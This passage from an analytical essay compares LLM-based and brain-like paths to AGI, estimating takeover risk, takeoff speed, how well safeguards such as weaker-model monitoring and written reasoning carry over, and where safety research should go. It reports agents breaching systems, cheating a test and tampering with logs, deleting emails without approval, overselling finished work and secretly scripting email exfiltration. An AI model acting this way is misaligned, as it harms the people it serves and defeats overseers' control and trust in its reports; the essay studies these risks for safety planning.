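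A new paradigm could turn out safer than LLMs. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier post argued that possible new paradigms vary widely in how safe they are, and that developers of a truly brain-like AI could try to make it altruistic for the same reasons some people are. Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because programmers would write the AI's reward function directly, whereas evolution could shape people's desires only indirectly, by selecting for the genes behind their drives. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as the results, much as a person can sincerely want to be a good friend.

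But Byrnes's argument is about AI that learns from reward, and developers can build that without any new idea. Christiano expected developers to train prosaic AGI this way. He imagined an automated company that maximised its profit partly by selling cheaper products, but also by manipulating people and influencing governments. David Silver's plan to reach superintelligence without human data could also be prosaic. The risk of takeover may depend less on whether AGI needs a new idea than on how much of its behaviour comes from human examples.

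### LLM agents in 2026

*Alignment will happen by default*, a forum post from November 2025, argues for optimism based on experience with LLMs. It says that as developers applied more and more reinforcement learning, the models became smarter but stayed nice and somewhat naive, like "the world's smartest 12-year-old". The events of 2026 have made this case harder to believe.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board from separate sandboxes (isolated test environments), according to Greenblatt's summary. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat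 on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

California sued OpenAI in November. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that the complaint alleges about 700 agents took some 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, and that OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits in at least 80 cases. OpenAI disputes the state's account and says the suit singles it out for a risk the whole industry faces.

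Other cases involve smaller breaches. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete but to wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests that the agent lost the instruction when it compressed her large inbox to fit its working memory. The same article describes an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs. That rate must depend heavily on the tasks the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often agents do this in ordinary use.

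*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. In April, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which lists more mundane faults. Models oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't, mostly on harder tasks.

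These cases have different implications for the path. Yue's agent apparently lost an instruction, which is a memory problem and is little evidence of what the agent was trying to achieve. Coaching a whistleblower could even come from human values that a model had learned too well. The Hugging Face attack looks much more like what Byrnes worries about, because hundreds of agents kept pursuing a good score by means their developers had forbidden.

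Byrnes had described a possible mechanism a year earlier. In his account, some of a pretrained model's good behaviour is reliable, and some would turn into betrayal if an opportunity arose. Human raters can't tell the two apart, so training on their ratings increases both. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success however the model achieves it, which he expects to increase the share of behaviour that is treacherous. If he is right, the prosaic path loses some of its advantage as developers do more of this training.

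Still, the agents seem to have been trying to get a good test score, which is very different from trying to take over the world. At least one refused to join in. In a passage that readers quote in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, it describes another agent's uploads as malicious. Its refusal suggests that these systems can still behave as a decent person would, though one case is little evidence of how common this is.

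Experiments also suggest that human text can make a model safer or more dangerous, and that developers have some control over which. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter LLMs from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Models trained on more text about misaligned AI could end up less aligned, while more positive text about AI improved alignment, and the improvement lasted through later training. However, these models were small, and the benefit might not survive the amount of reinforcement learning now used to train leading agents.

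Byrnes doesn't think developers could stay safe by sticking to LLMs. He thinks LLMs that get their abilities from imitation will never reach superintelligence, and that LLMs could reach it only if developers made them pursue goals by whatever means work. In that case, the prosaic path would be almost as dangerous as the one he expects.

Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose someone seals millions of LLMs in a simulated world for thousands of years and later finds that they have invented new sciences and technologies, as people did. The LLMs would have needed some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks the only way that would work for that long is to judge ideas by their consequences, and that what the models had learned from human text would gradually lose its influence.

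A commenter replied that humans in the box would also judge ideas by their consequences, but their social instincts would keep most of them from becoming ruthless. An LLM might have absorbed something similar from people and might keep it as it learned. The commenter expected developers to create ruthless systems by accident, but thought Byrnes hadn't answered this version of the optimists' case. That criticism seems right, because Byrnes shows only that human influence could fade. Whether that influence does fade depends on how the system learns, and nobody has run anything like the experiment.

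### How much warning people would get

People have a better chance of controlling a dangerous system if weaker versions appear first. A developer who wants a much stronger LLM usually has to buy many more chips, which takes time and is hard to hide. If a new method needs very little computing power, a small group could train a system on a few existing chips and then run huge numbers of copies on hardware that companies had installed for LLMs. The group could rent that hardware, or a misaligned system could break into it.

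Byrnes thinks a gaming graphics card might be enough to train an AGI, so he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to do it once they know how. He thinks there may be enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs. He also guesses that superintelligence will arrive before the new method reaches the market, in a world much like today's. People would then not have years of public mistakes by weaker versions to learn from.

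In his 2025 reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt gave "maybe 3%" to a version of this scenario. In it, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in less than two weeks, using less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips, before any larger and better-resourced group has created powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other groups aren't deliberately holding back AI progress for a sustained period, for example because of regulation. He added that he would probably go slightly higher in a formal forecast, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

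An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 32 of them running at full speed would perform about 4 × 10²² in two weeks. Byrnes guesses that training an AGI from scratch would take 2 × 10²² operations, or about a week on those chips. Greenblatt estimates 3 × 10²³ operations for a human lifetime, which would take the same chips about three and a half months. A two-week jump is therefore only plausible if Byrnes is roughly right about efficiency, or if most of the training happens while the system still looks unimpressive.

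Greenblatt expects more gradual change even if LLMs aren't the final paradigm. He thinks the first version of a new method will be weak and inefficient, so large companies with plenty of computing power would probably reach advanced AI before a small team does. He also treats the history of LLMs as some evidence about how fast a later paradigm would improve. He expected takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, to last from about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

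He also counts the investment boom as evidence against the sudden scenario. People who expected gradual change predicted that AI would attract huge sums before it became superhuman, whereas the sudden scenario implies little about investment either way. He thinks this evidence favors gradual change by about two to one, which should lower a 50% probability of sudden change to 33%, but a 90% probability only to 82%.

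Greenblatt gave a 10% chance of a jump worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research. That estimate covers more than Byrnes's scenario, because either a new paradigm or a burst of algorithmic progress could cause the jump, and a large company could cause it with plenty of hardware over several months. Greenblatt equated two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, though he wasn't sure the comparison was meaningful. That would be twentyfold growth each year, about twice the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures.

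The 3% and 10% estimates cover all paths to advanced AI. If the small-team scenario can only happen on a non-prosaic path, its probability given that path must be higher than 3%. For example, if a non-prosaic path had an illustrative 35% chance, the scenario's probability given that path would be about 9%. Byrnes would put it far higher, but 9% is still high enough to matter when the outcome is a catastrophe.

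Byrnes thinks gradual change requires a bottleneck that lets a new system do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further research, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. His analogy is AlphaZero. Getting a program that learns from scratch to play as well as a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it much better than any human takes little more. Greenblatt could reply that inefficiency is such a bottleneck, because a bad early version would need expensive hardware. Byrnes's low estimate of the computation required is therefore central to the disagreement.

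Smooth technical progress can still have sudden effects. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier post pointed out that as long as people have to check an AI's work, using it can't cost less than the checking. Once the AI is reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work, the need for human labour could drop very quickly. A prosaic path might therefore give researchers years of warning while most other people notice little until late.

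The incidents of 2026 show that early warnings can change behaviour. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks have restricted which systems their agents can reach and how long the agents can work, and have prepared to keep operating if they must shut an agent down. If the first capable agents had also been superintelligent, there would have been no reason to take these steps after the Hugging Face attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get.

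But a warning helps only if people notice it in time. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That eight-day delay is more than half of a two-week takeoff. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company took months to discover and disclose two incidents that it rated critical. A path with several years of weaker systems leaves enough time for delays like these, but Byrnes's path might not.

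Slow change also helps because some safety plans use AI to control AI. Forethought argues that the most viable ways of preventing a takeover rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, strengthen computer security and help with alignment research. If AI improves very quickly, the trusted models soon fall too far behind to help. This could happen on a prosaic path too, if automated research speeds up progress enough. But that research would probably take place in a few giant data centres, so governments would at least know where to look.

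### Whether today's safeguards would still work

Most current safety research concerns LLMs, and it is unclear how much of it would help with a different kind of AI. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt said that training on human feedback, interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do) would all carry over straightforwardly. He expects any new method to be combined with LLMs at first, so researchers could adapt their tools along the way. Control seems especially likely to carry over, since cutting off an agent's access to passwords doesn't depend on how the agent learned.

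Byrnes disagrees most clearly about using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. He doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy enough to be the first supervisor. A supervisor would also have to learn the stronger system's new ideas in order to judge them, and its motives might change as it did. Spot checks would be difficult too. If an AGI had spent six months planning a company, a supervisor who hadn't followed its reasoning couldn't easily tell whether one decision was good.

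The last two problems come from continual learning, and they would also affect an LLM whose weights kept changing after release. Developers test a model before release, assuming customers will use the same model. If it keeps learning, a test in January may reveal little about how it behaves in June. A prosaic path could include continual learning, so some safeguards may fail even if AGI needs no new idea.

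Written reasoning is a useful safeguard because today's LLMs often work through a problem in words before they act. The refusing agent's reasoning shows why it stayed out of the attack, and investigators could search the other agents' reasoning for their motives. A brain-like AGI might plan without producing any text. This safeguard could weaken on a prosaic path too, if developers find that models think more efficiently in a private shorthand or in strings of numbers. A model can also write reasons that don't match what determined its answer.

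Rules based on training compute depend more directly on the path. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

| System | Training computation | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 times above |
| Brain-like AGI, by Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 500 times below |
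| AGI as efficient as a brain, by Greenblatt's estimate | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 33 times below |
| First version, if a thousand times less efficient | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 30 times above |

The last row uses Greenblatt's guess about how inefficient an early brain-like algorithm might be. If he is right, the rule would cover the first version but not later, more efficient ones. If Byrnes is right, it would cover none of them. Byrnes thinks knowing where the giant data centres are would help only slightly, and he sees no realistic way to regulate researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results online.

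Christiano was more hopeful about safeguards carrying over, because he expected any AGI to share many techniques with a prosaic one. He also estimated the most that researchers could lose by starting before they know the details. Suppose each possible design needs a completely different alignment method, and the most likely design has probability *p*. Someone who works on that design now has a chance *p* of helping, so knowing the right design in advance would make their first hour of work at most 1/*p* times as valuable, or four times if *p* is 25%.

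This is an average, and Christiano acknowledged in the comments that work on the wrong design might be worth far less. It also requires someone to have thought of the most likely design. Byrnes can at least study the brain before anybody finds its algorithm.

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held nearly the opposite view about which path is safer. As Christiano described it, they thought people would probably have to understand intelligence much more deeply before they could align an AGI. On this view, a prosaic path is dangerous because developers could reach AGI without that understanding. A new theory of intelligence might make AGI safer if it also explained how to choose an AI's goals, but it might not explain that. Byrnes's missing algorithm, for example, would explain how a system learns, but developers would still have to work out what to reward.

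Christiano thought it unreasonable to be confident that aligning prosaic AGI is impossible, because that would mean ruling out every solution anyone might find. If it were impossible, he wanted to know early, because developers couldn't catch up on safety after building AGI and would have to agree not to build it. The strength of MIRI's view is easy to exaggerate. In the forum thread *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, a more optimistic participant admitted to answering a "stereotyped caricature" of it, since people at MIRI said little about their views.

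Safeguards can only carry over if they work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) counts dishonesty, reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend) and resistance to deliberate attacks among the problems that nobody has fully solved for LLMs. A prosaic path would let researchers keep working on these problems in systems they already have, though they might not solve them in time.

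### Observation and conjecture

People know what many of the agents did in 2026, but they know much less about why. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outside researchers to investigate in such cases, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused the behaviour. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, OpenAI points in its report to a combination of unusual test conditions, a very persistent model and interaction between agents. These explanations are compatible, since training could have made the model so persistent.

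Training meant to make AI safer may have caused an OpenAI agent to misbehave. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had written scripts, which it never ran, to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. Apollo Research, METR and two other groups are due to get access to OpenAI's training data and intermediate models. However, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

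| Question | Observed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Does human text make AI safer? | Changing the text about AI changed how well aligned small LLMs were | The benefit survives much more reinforcement learning, or fades |
| Does learning from reward make AI ruthless? | Game-playing programs exploited loopholes, and LLM agents cheated and broke into other systems | A brain-like AGI would scheme against people by default |
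| Would a new method spread suddenly? | Companies have already installed very large numbers of AI chips | The method would need few of them and improve within weeks |
| Would safeguards carry over? | Current methods work partially on LLMs | They would work on a system that keeps learning or doesn't reason in words |

All the direct evidence about advanced AI agents comes from LLMs. It has made the prosaic path look more dangerous than it did in 2025, without making a brain-like path look safer. This narrows the apparent gap in danger between the two paths only for someone who had expected LLM agents to behave better, and Byrnes, for one, had already warned that reinforcement learning would make them behave worse.

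## Combining date and path in risk estimates and research priorities

The chance of a takeover if AGI arrives in, say, 2033 depends partly on which path led to it. A forecaster who doesn't know the path can estimate the risk on each one, weight each estimate by the chance that AGI arriving in that period came by that path, and add the results:

P(takeover | period) = P(prosaic | period) × P(takeover | prosaic, period) + P(non-prosaic | period) × P(takeover | non-prosaic, period).

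The worked example already gives the path probabilities. Suppose its forecaster also agrees with Byrnes that a new paradigm would be more dangerous than LLMs, but thinks both paths become safer with time because people will be better prepared. The table adds risks that fit these beliefs. They are invented, like the rest of the example.

| AGI arrives | Prosaic share | Risk if prosaic | Risk if non-prosaic | Overall risk |
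|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 86% | 20% | 50% | 24% |
| 2031–35 | 56% | 15% | 45% | 28% |
| 2036–45 | 25% | 10% | 40% | 33% |

For an arrival by the end of 2030, 0.86 × 20% is 17% and 0.14 × 50% is 7%, which gives 24%.

Between the earliest period and the latest, the risk falls by ten points on each path. The overall risk still rises by about eight points, because later arrivals are mostly non-prosaic, which is the riskier path. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Similarly, a hospital can get better at treating every disease and still see its death rate rise if more of its patients have the deadliest diseases.

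The reversal happens only if the non-prosaic path is much more dangerous than the prosaic one. If we change the invented risks on the non-prosaic path to 25%, 20% and 15%, the overall risk falls with time, from 21% to 17% to 14%. The overall risk equals the prosaic risk plus the non-prosaic share times the gap in risk between the two paths. From the earliest period to the latest, the prosaic risk falls by 10 points and the non-prosaic share rises by 61 points. These effects cancel when 0.61 times the gap equals 10 points, so the gap must be about 16 points. A forecaster with these arrival dates can therefore tell whether late AGI is more dangerous without knowing either risk precisely.

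The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the system that takes over might not be the one that first reached AGI. If LLMs automate AI research and then invent another kind of system, as Greenblatt's estimates allow, people would face the new system's dangers even though AGI came by a prosaic path. Suppose this happens in half of the prosaic cases, and the risk in those cases is the same as on the non-prosaic path (both assumptions are again invented). The overall risk would then be 37%, 37% and 36% in the three periods, so knowing the date would barely change a forecaster's estimate of the danger.

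The formula also works with other ways of dividing up the possibilities. A forecaster who thinks the danger comes from learning by reward, rather than from a method's novelty, should separate systems that mostly imitate people from systems that don't. David Silver's project would then belong with Byrnes's brain-like AGI, although it could well succeed without a new idea. Dividing by novelty would put one of the more dangerous possibilities on the prosaic side and make the two paths look more alike than the forecaster thinks they are.

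### Treating date and path as independent

Using one probability for the prosaic path at every date can distort risk estimates. In the example, AGI has a 77.5% chance of arriving by 2045, and 47.5 of those percentage points are prosaic, so the average prosaic share is 61%. The next table applies that share to every date, using the original invented risks.

| AGI arrives | Overall risk | Overall risk with a 61% prosaic share throughout |
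|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 24% | 32% |
| 2031–35 | 28% | 27% |
| 2036–45 | 33% | 22% |

The shortcut makes early AGI look more dangerous than late AGI, even though the forecaster's own beliefs imply the opposite. The forecaster might then put too much effort into projects that produce results by 2030 and too little into those that produce results in 2040.

Someone who quotes only a single probability of catastrophe could easily miss this mistake, because assuming independence doesn't change the total here. With either column, the chance that AGI arrives by 2045 and then takes over is 21%. The gap between the paths is 30 points in every period, so the excess in the early period exactly cancels the shortfall later. If the gap changed over time, the total would usually be wrong too.

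### What a delay would do

In the example, overall risk rises with time mainly because later AGI is more likely to have come from a non-prosaic path. This isn't a reason to build AGI quickly, since delaying a particular project doesn't turn it into a different kind of AI. If developers were about to reach AGI by scaling before the end of 2030, and a pause moved the same achievement into 2031–35, the illustrative risk would fall from 20% to 15%.

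But a delay could also change the path, because somebody might find a new idea during the pause and reach AGI that way first. The risk would then be 45%. If *q* is the chance of this happening, the risk after the pause is 15% + 30% × *q*, which exceeds the original 20% if *q* is above one in six. A pause that stops only large training runs is more likely to have this effect than one that slows all research toward AGI.

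Byrnes has a similar worry. He would like AGI to come later, but thinks it will come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. Campaigns against AI mostly target LLMs, so these researchers can say that they dislike LLMs too and present their own work as the safer alternative. He has noticed them describing it with words such as "controllability" and "robustness", and thinks they are generally sincere. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group opposes increasing AI capabilities under any paradigm. That addresses the criticism of PauseAI's message, but a law based on training compute would still miss the research that Byrnes fears most.

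### Why Forethought thinks later is safer

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought compared three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They concluded that the risk of takeover is quite likely to be lower in the later scenarios, for three reasons.

The field of AI safety is growing quickly, so it would have more money and researchers if advanced AI arrived later. The world would also have another 8 or 18 years to make progress in subjects such as cybersecurity and philosophy, perhaps with help from AI at roughly today's level. Takeoff is also expected to be slower in that case, which would give institutions more warning and more time to use AI systems that people can still control.

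They expect a slower takeoff partly because AI can speed up its own development in several ways, some slower than others: writing better software, designing better chips, or helping to produce more chips. Improving software is the fastest and will probably be automated first, whereas a later takeoff is more likely to depend on building factories. They also point out that if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will come later and progress after it will be slower.

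Taylor and MacAskill think the best argument on the other side is that an early superintelligence is especially likely to come from today's paradigm, which might be unusually safe because it starts from human text. They accept that this makes takeover less likely on short timelines, but don't think it outweighs the other considerations.

In terms of the formula, they accept that the mix of paths gets more dangerous with time but expect the risk within each path to fall faster. This matches the version of the example in which the non-prosaic path is only five points riskier. But Forethought didn't publish estimates of takeover risk for the three scenarios, so it's hard to tell how large a gap between the paths would change the conclusion. The note came out six months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who has come to see LLMs as more dangerous since January, but hasn't changed their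 mind about other kinds of AI, has somewhat more reason to agree that later is safer.

The argument about takeoff is less convincing if the path is non-prosaic. It assumes that AGI comes late because every step is hard. On Byrnes's view, AGI might come late because one idea is hard to find, and progress could be very fast once somebody finds it. By 2045 there would also be many more chips to run the AGI on. A forecaster who takes this seriously might think the non-prosaic risk rises with time. If it went from 40% to 45% to 50% (these numbers are also invented) and the prosaic risks stayed the same, the overall risk would go from 23% to 28% to 40%.

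More years of preparation would help on either path, but only if people prepare for the kind of AI that arrives. Another 18 years of research on LLMs might do little to make a very different system safe.

### Christiano's tenfold weighting

Someone deciding what to work on needs to consider leverage as well as risk. Leverage is how much a unit of work improves the outcome if a particular scenario occurs. It can be low even in a scenario where catastrophe is likely, either because nobody can do anything about it or because so many people are already working on it that one more hardly matters. A scenario's importance for planning is its probability multiplied by its leverage.

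In 2016 Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment research matters perhaps ten times as much if AGI comes within 15 years as it does if AGI comes later. He based the guess on diminishing returns. If AGI comes late, many more people will have worked on the problem by then, so an hour today makes less difference.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) had made the general case a year earlier in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks in future. Other things being equal, it is therefore better to work early and to work on risks that might come early. Cotton-Barratt argued that people might be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon. These scenarios were relatively unlikely, but there would be no time to address them later.

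A factor of ten could arise in a simple model where each doubling of the total work on a problem is equally useful, so that the value of one more hour is proportional to 1 divided by the total. If the amount of work has always grown by a fraction *g* each year, the total is (1 + *g*)¹⁰ times as large after ten more years. An hour today is then worth that many times more if AGI comes in five years than if it comes in 15. Forethought gives a growth rate of 10–25% a year for the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety. The factor is 2.6 at 10% and 9.3 at 25%. Christiano's ten is therefore at the high end for a ten-year difference, but would be about right for a fast-growing field.

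The worked example illustrates how much this weighting changes each path's importance. The table covers only arrivals by 2045, and all its figures come from the example's invented probabilities.

| What counts | Prosaic share |
|---|---|
| Every arrival of AGI, weighted equally | 61% |
| Every arrival, with tenfold weight up to 2035 | 72% |
| Every arrival, with tenfold weight up to 2030 | 81% |
| Only arrivals that lead to takeover, weighted equally | 39% |
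| Only arrivals that lead to takeover, with tenfold weight up to 2035 | 51% |

Giving arrivals by 2035 ten times the weight of later ones raises the prosaic share from 61% to 72%. A larger weight would add little, because ignoring every arrival after 2035 would raise the share only to 74%. The choice of cut-off year matters more. Christiano's 15 years end in 2031, and using the nearest boundary in the example, the end of 2030, raises the share to 81%.

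But the goal is to prevent takeovers, so arrivals that would have gone well anyway should count for less. On the original risks, only 39% of takeovers come by the prosaic path, even though most AGI arrives that way. The tenfold weighting brings this to 51%. Two people who agree on every date, every path probability and Christiano's factor of ten can therefore still disagree about whether to focus on LLMs, because one of them thinks a new paradigm would be much more dangerous.

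That doesn't mean half of all safety work should ignore LLMs. Reducing the risk also depends on what researchers can usefully do now, and they know far more about LLMs than about a system nobody has invented.

### Forethought's estimate of leverage

Taylor and MacAskill objected to the claim that short timelines obviously have the highest leverage. They argued that the claim ignores how well the future would go if a takeover were prevented. To account for this, they multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of a future without takeover.

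Taylor and MacAskill estimated that value very roughly. They assumed that most of it lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one means avoiding several other failures. Each then guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, given that people had avoided the ones listed above it. In the table, Taylor's figure comes before MacAskill's.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
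| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with influence have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and strike good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
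| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Taylor's estimate for concentration of power is an example of how they chose these numbers. If AI research is automated in 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining enough power to dominate every rival, and a 22% risk that a tiny group then seizes control. She gives China a 10% chance of dominance, with about a 50% risk of such a seizure if that happens. The total risk of extreme concentration is therefore 24%, and the table lists the remaining 76% as the chance of avoiding it. If automation comes in 2045, she thinks a coup in the United States is less likely, but she raises China's chance of dominance to 50%.

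Both of them find that the future is worth most in the 2035 scenario. It comes out 30–50% more valuable than in 2027, mainly because a sudden takeoff makes extreme power concentration more likely. They also put it 55–90% above 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. (The upper figure seems to contain a slip. The note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her four numbers multiply to 0.16, which makes the 2035 scenario about 75% more valuable.)

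These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Forethought describes the note as rough, and Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short scenario first. Their general point is more reliable. Comparing scenarios only by how much people could reduce the risk in each leaves out half of the calculation.

Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. If Christiano's factor of ten applies to them, they would meet it easily.

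If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, funders will have little time to start organisations or train people, so tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. With a later date and a slower takeoff, a funder might be able to pay for huge numbers of AI researchers that are about as capable as people and still under control. Forethought therefore suggests that funders focus on dates closer to 2035. It tentatively suggests 2045 for work that improves the future without affecting the risk of AI takeover, such as preventing coups, since that work only matters if humanity avoids takeover.

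Forethought's advice is about dates, but because date and path are correlated, it also applies to paths. A funder who aims at 2035 but pays only for research on LLMs is planning for a late date while assuming the path that goes with an early one. The same applies to someone who works on the risk of coups in the 2045 scenario and assumes that a few companies with giant data centres will control AI. Taylor and MacAskill partly allow for this, saying that the current paradigm may have reached its limits by 2035 and that other companies may have overtaken today's leaders.

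### Planning for a broad range of dates

Even with a careful forecast, a plan has to allow for several possible dates. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A government that planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would ignore 65% of the probability.

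Ord warns officials against two mistakes. The first is choosing whichever date suits them because experts consider it credible. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts consider that credible too. The second is waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved, which probably won't happen until transformative AI is almost here and only crude responses are left.

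Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge against an early date by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He gives almost the opposite advice to people who already work on AI risk, because he suspects they have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that too little work was being done on early scenarios. If Ord is right, this community has since corrected that problem and perhaps overcorrected.

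Ord's main evidence for slow projects comes from his own career. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much more to effective charities, and 17 years later it has over 10,000 members. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might come too soon for it to matter. People working on those risks now tell him the book inspired them. Successes like these are easier to remember than projects that failed, but they show that worries about timing can be wrong.

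A book takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He acknowledges that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can be a stronger reason for immediate work than the chance of being too late. If someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses it would still be their best option about half the time after considering them.

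How much to discount a slow project depends heavily on the path to AGI, but Ord applies the same discount to all of them. Suppose two five-year projects finish at the end of 2031, one useful only if AGI comes by a prosaic path and the other only if it comes by a non-prosaic path. By the example's invented probabilities, 68% of the prosaic arrivals before 2046 would come too early for the first project, leaving it about a third of its value. Only 23% of the non-prosaic arrivals before 2046 would come too early for the second, leaving it more than three quarters. Slow research therefore suits the non-prosaic path much better, while someone working on LLMs has good reason to want results within a year or two.

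Longer timelines should also change how people plan. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will have held two more presidential elections, today's leading AI companies may have lost their lead, and restrictions on chip exports may have pushed China to build a better chip industry. He therefore suggests being less attached to plans that depend on who holds power now, and more open to ideas that couldn't work yet. He also advises against statements that will discredit people who worry about AI if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

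One reader replied that most people should still focus on early dates. The reader gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years. They also thought that work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late date is less useful if AGI comes early. Forethought similarly argues that research for short timelines builds a community that can later turn to other problems. Skills and institutions built for an early date probably do stay useful if AGI comes late. This is less clear for techniques, because a late date also makes it more likely that AGI will be a different kind of system.

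### Work that does not assume LLMs

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that funders could neglect slow projects even if they all estimated timelines correctly. Suppose every funder ranks projects correctly and pays for the top few. If those would all help within ten years, nobody funds projects that would help in 30 years, although the best overall plan would include some. People then stop proposing such projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see few good ones to support. To avoid this, funders need to consider what everyone else is paying for.

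The same reasoning applies to paths, and the earlier model of diminishing returns roughly indicates how much effort each should get. If each doubling of effort on a path is equally useful, effort is best divided in proportion to the paths' importance. In the worked example, the non-prosaic path would get 28% of the effort if arrivals up to 2035 are weighted tenfold, and 49% if only arrivals that lead to takeover count.

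Actual work seems to be far more concentrated on LLMs. Suppose, in line with Byrnes's guess, that 95% of safety work assumes LLMs and 5% doesn't. The next table gives the value of one more hour of work on the non-prosaic path, as a multiple of the value of one more hour on LLMs. That multiple depends heavily on how much of the LLM work would carry over to a new paradigm. All the inputs are illustrative.

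| Share of LLM work that carries over | If the non-prosaic path has 28% of the importance | If it has 49% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 times | 18 times |
| A quarter | About equal | 1.8 times |
| Half | 0.5 times | 0.9 times |

The case for moving researchers away from LLMs is overwhelming if none of the work on LLMs carries over to non-prosaic AI, but there is no case if half of it does. Greenblatt and Byrnes's disagreement about how much would carry over therefore matters more to this decision than the exact probability of either path. Researchers could partly settle the disagreement now by testing today's techniques on small systems that keep learning or that start without human data.

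Byrnes also argues that the work can't wait until the new paradigm appears, because he expects superintelligence to follow quickly. He doesn't expect much help from AI systems of the new kind. He thinks that by the time they were good enough to contribute to alignment research, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence, which would need only a little more trial and error. Anyone who expects a slower takeoff can reasonably leave more of the work for later.

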